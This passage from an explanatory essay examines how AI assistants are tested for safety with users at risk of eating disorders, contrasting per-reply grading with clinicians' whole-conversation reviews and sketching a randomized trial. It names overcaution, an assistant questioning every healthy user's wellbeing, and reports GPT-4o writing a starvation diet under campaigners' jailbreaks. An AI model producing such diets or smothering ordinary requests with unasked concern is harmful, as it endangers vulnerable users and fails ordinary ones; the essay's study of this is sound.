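The study is of limited use for eating disorders in particular. The main experiment used one subcategory from each category, so the data for most models include only one kind of self-harm text, which may have been about suicide or self-injury rather than eating disorders. Only nine models were tested on all 57 subcategories. H also doesn't estimate what a woman would receive if she asked a chatbot for a diet, because her request isn't the kind of work task the study used.

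Like the campaigners' jailbreaks of 2023, Ma and colleagues' results suggest that safety training leaves models able to write such material, even if they rarely do so in ordinary chats. Members of pro-ana forums could therefore still obtain it by sharing ways round the safeguards.

### How 99% can fall short

Suppose a teenager sends an assistant four messages one evening. She asks for a light lunch idea, then for the calories in an apple. She says she has started eating in her room because dinner with her family has become unbearable, then asks how to make her mother's lasagne less fattening. The assistant answers each question accurately and politely.

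The same conversation can score 100% on one test and fail another without either grader making a mistake. A tester who checks each reply for dangerous advice will pass all four replies, because advice on a lighter lasagne isn't dangerous. A clinician who reads the whole conversation will see that a girl is withdrawing from family meals and that the assistant helped her eat less and never asked about dinner.

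This is probably the main reason Anthropic can report that its models answer over 99% of risky requests harmlessly while clinicians find leading models inadequate. Anthropic counts harmful replies, mostly to messages in which the risk is visible. The clinicians at mpathic also count help that the model should have given but didn't. They tested models from several companies and used longer conversations.

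The company's kind of test is still useful. GPT-4o wrote a starvation diet for the campaigners' invented 13-year-old, and a model that almost never does that is much safer for a real 13-year-old girl, even if it isn't a good therapist. Companies can also run this kind of test on every new model in many languages, while a psychologist can hold only so many conversations in a week.

Clinicians' tests also have a flaw if every invented user is at risk, because they can't detect unnecessary concern for healthy users. An assistant could raise its score by asking about the wellbeing of everyone who wants a lighter lasagne recipe, but most of those people only want the recipe and would soon stop using the assistant. Including healthy users who ask the same questions would show whether a model had learned to recognise signs of illness or had only become more cautious with everyone.

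### Whether anyone is healthier

All these tests grade what an assistant writes, and none tracks what users do afterwards, such as whether they eat dinner, call their treatment team or go to a pro-ana forum instead. Safer replies plausibly lead to better health, and very likely do when the request is for a starvation diet. For finer choices, such as whether to mention calories to someone with bulimia, the link rests on clinical opinion.

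The nearest evidence is a trial in which Heinz and colleagues tested a generative chatbot as a mental health treatment for adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list, according to Cheng's (2026) summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*.

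That result is encouraging because the chatbot composed its own replies, which Tessa did not do when researchers tested it. But the trial, like Tessa's, compared the chatbot only with a waiting list. Participants were also using a chatbot meant to help them, whereas someone who asks a general assistant for an 800-kilocalorie-a-day diet may not want that kind of help. And they were at raised risk of an eating disorder, which is very different from having established anorexia.

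A direct study of general assistants would be possible. Researchers could recruit adults recovering from an eating disorder, give half of them an assistant that withholds calorie figures and the other half one that doesn't, and count relapses over a year. Suppose that 30% relapse with the ordinary version and 25% with the more careful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

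(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250 people.

A single clinic would struggle to find 2,500 volunteers, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might not. Clinicians would have to consider both versions acceptable, which rules out testing a starvation diet but not the ban on numbers. Anthropic already offers Opus 4.6 without that ban and Opus 5 with it, but comparing the health of their users wouldn't show what the ban does, because users choose their own model and a woman who wants calorie figures can choose the one that will give them. The company would have to assign consenting volunteers to a version at random and ask them months later how they were eating.
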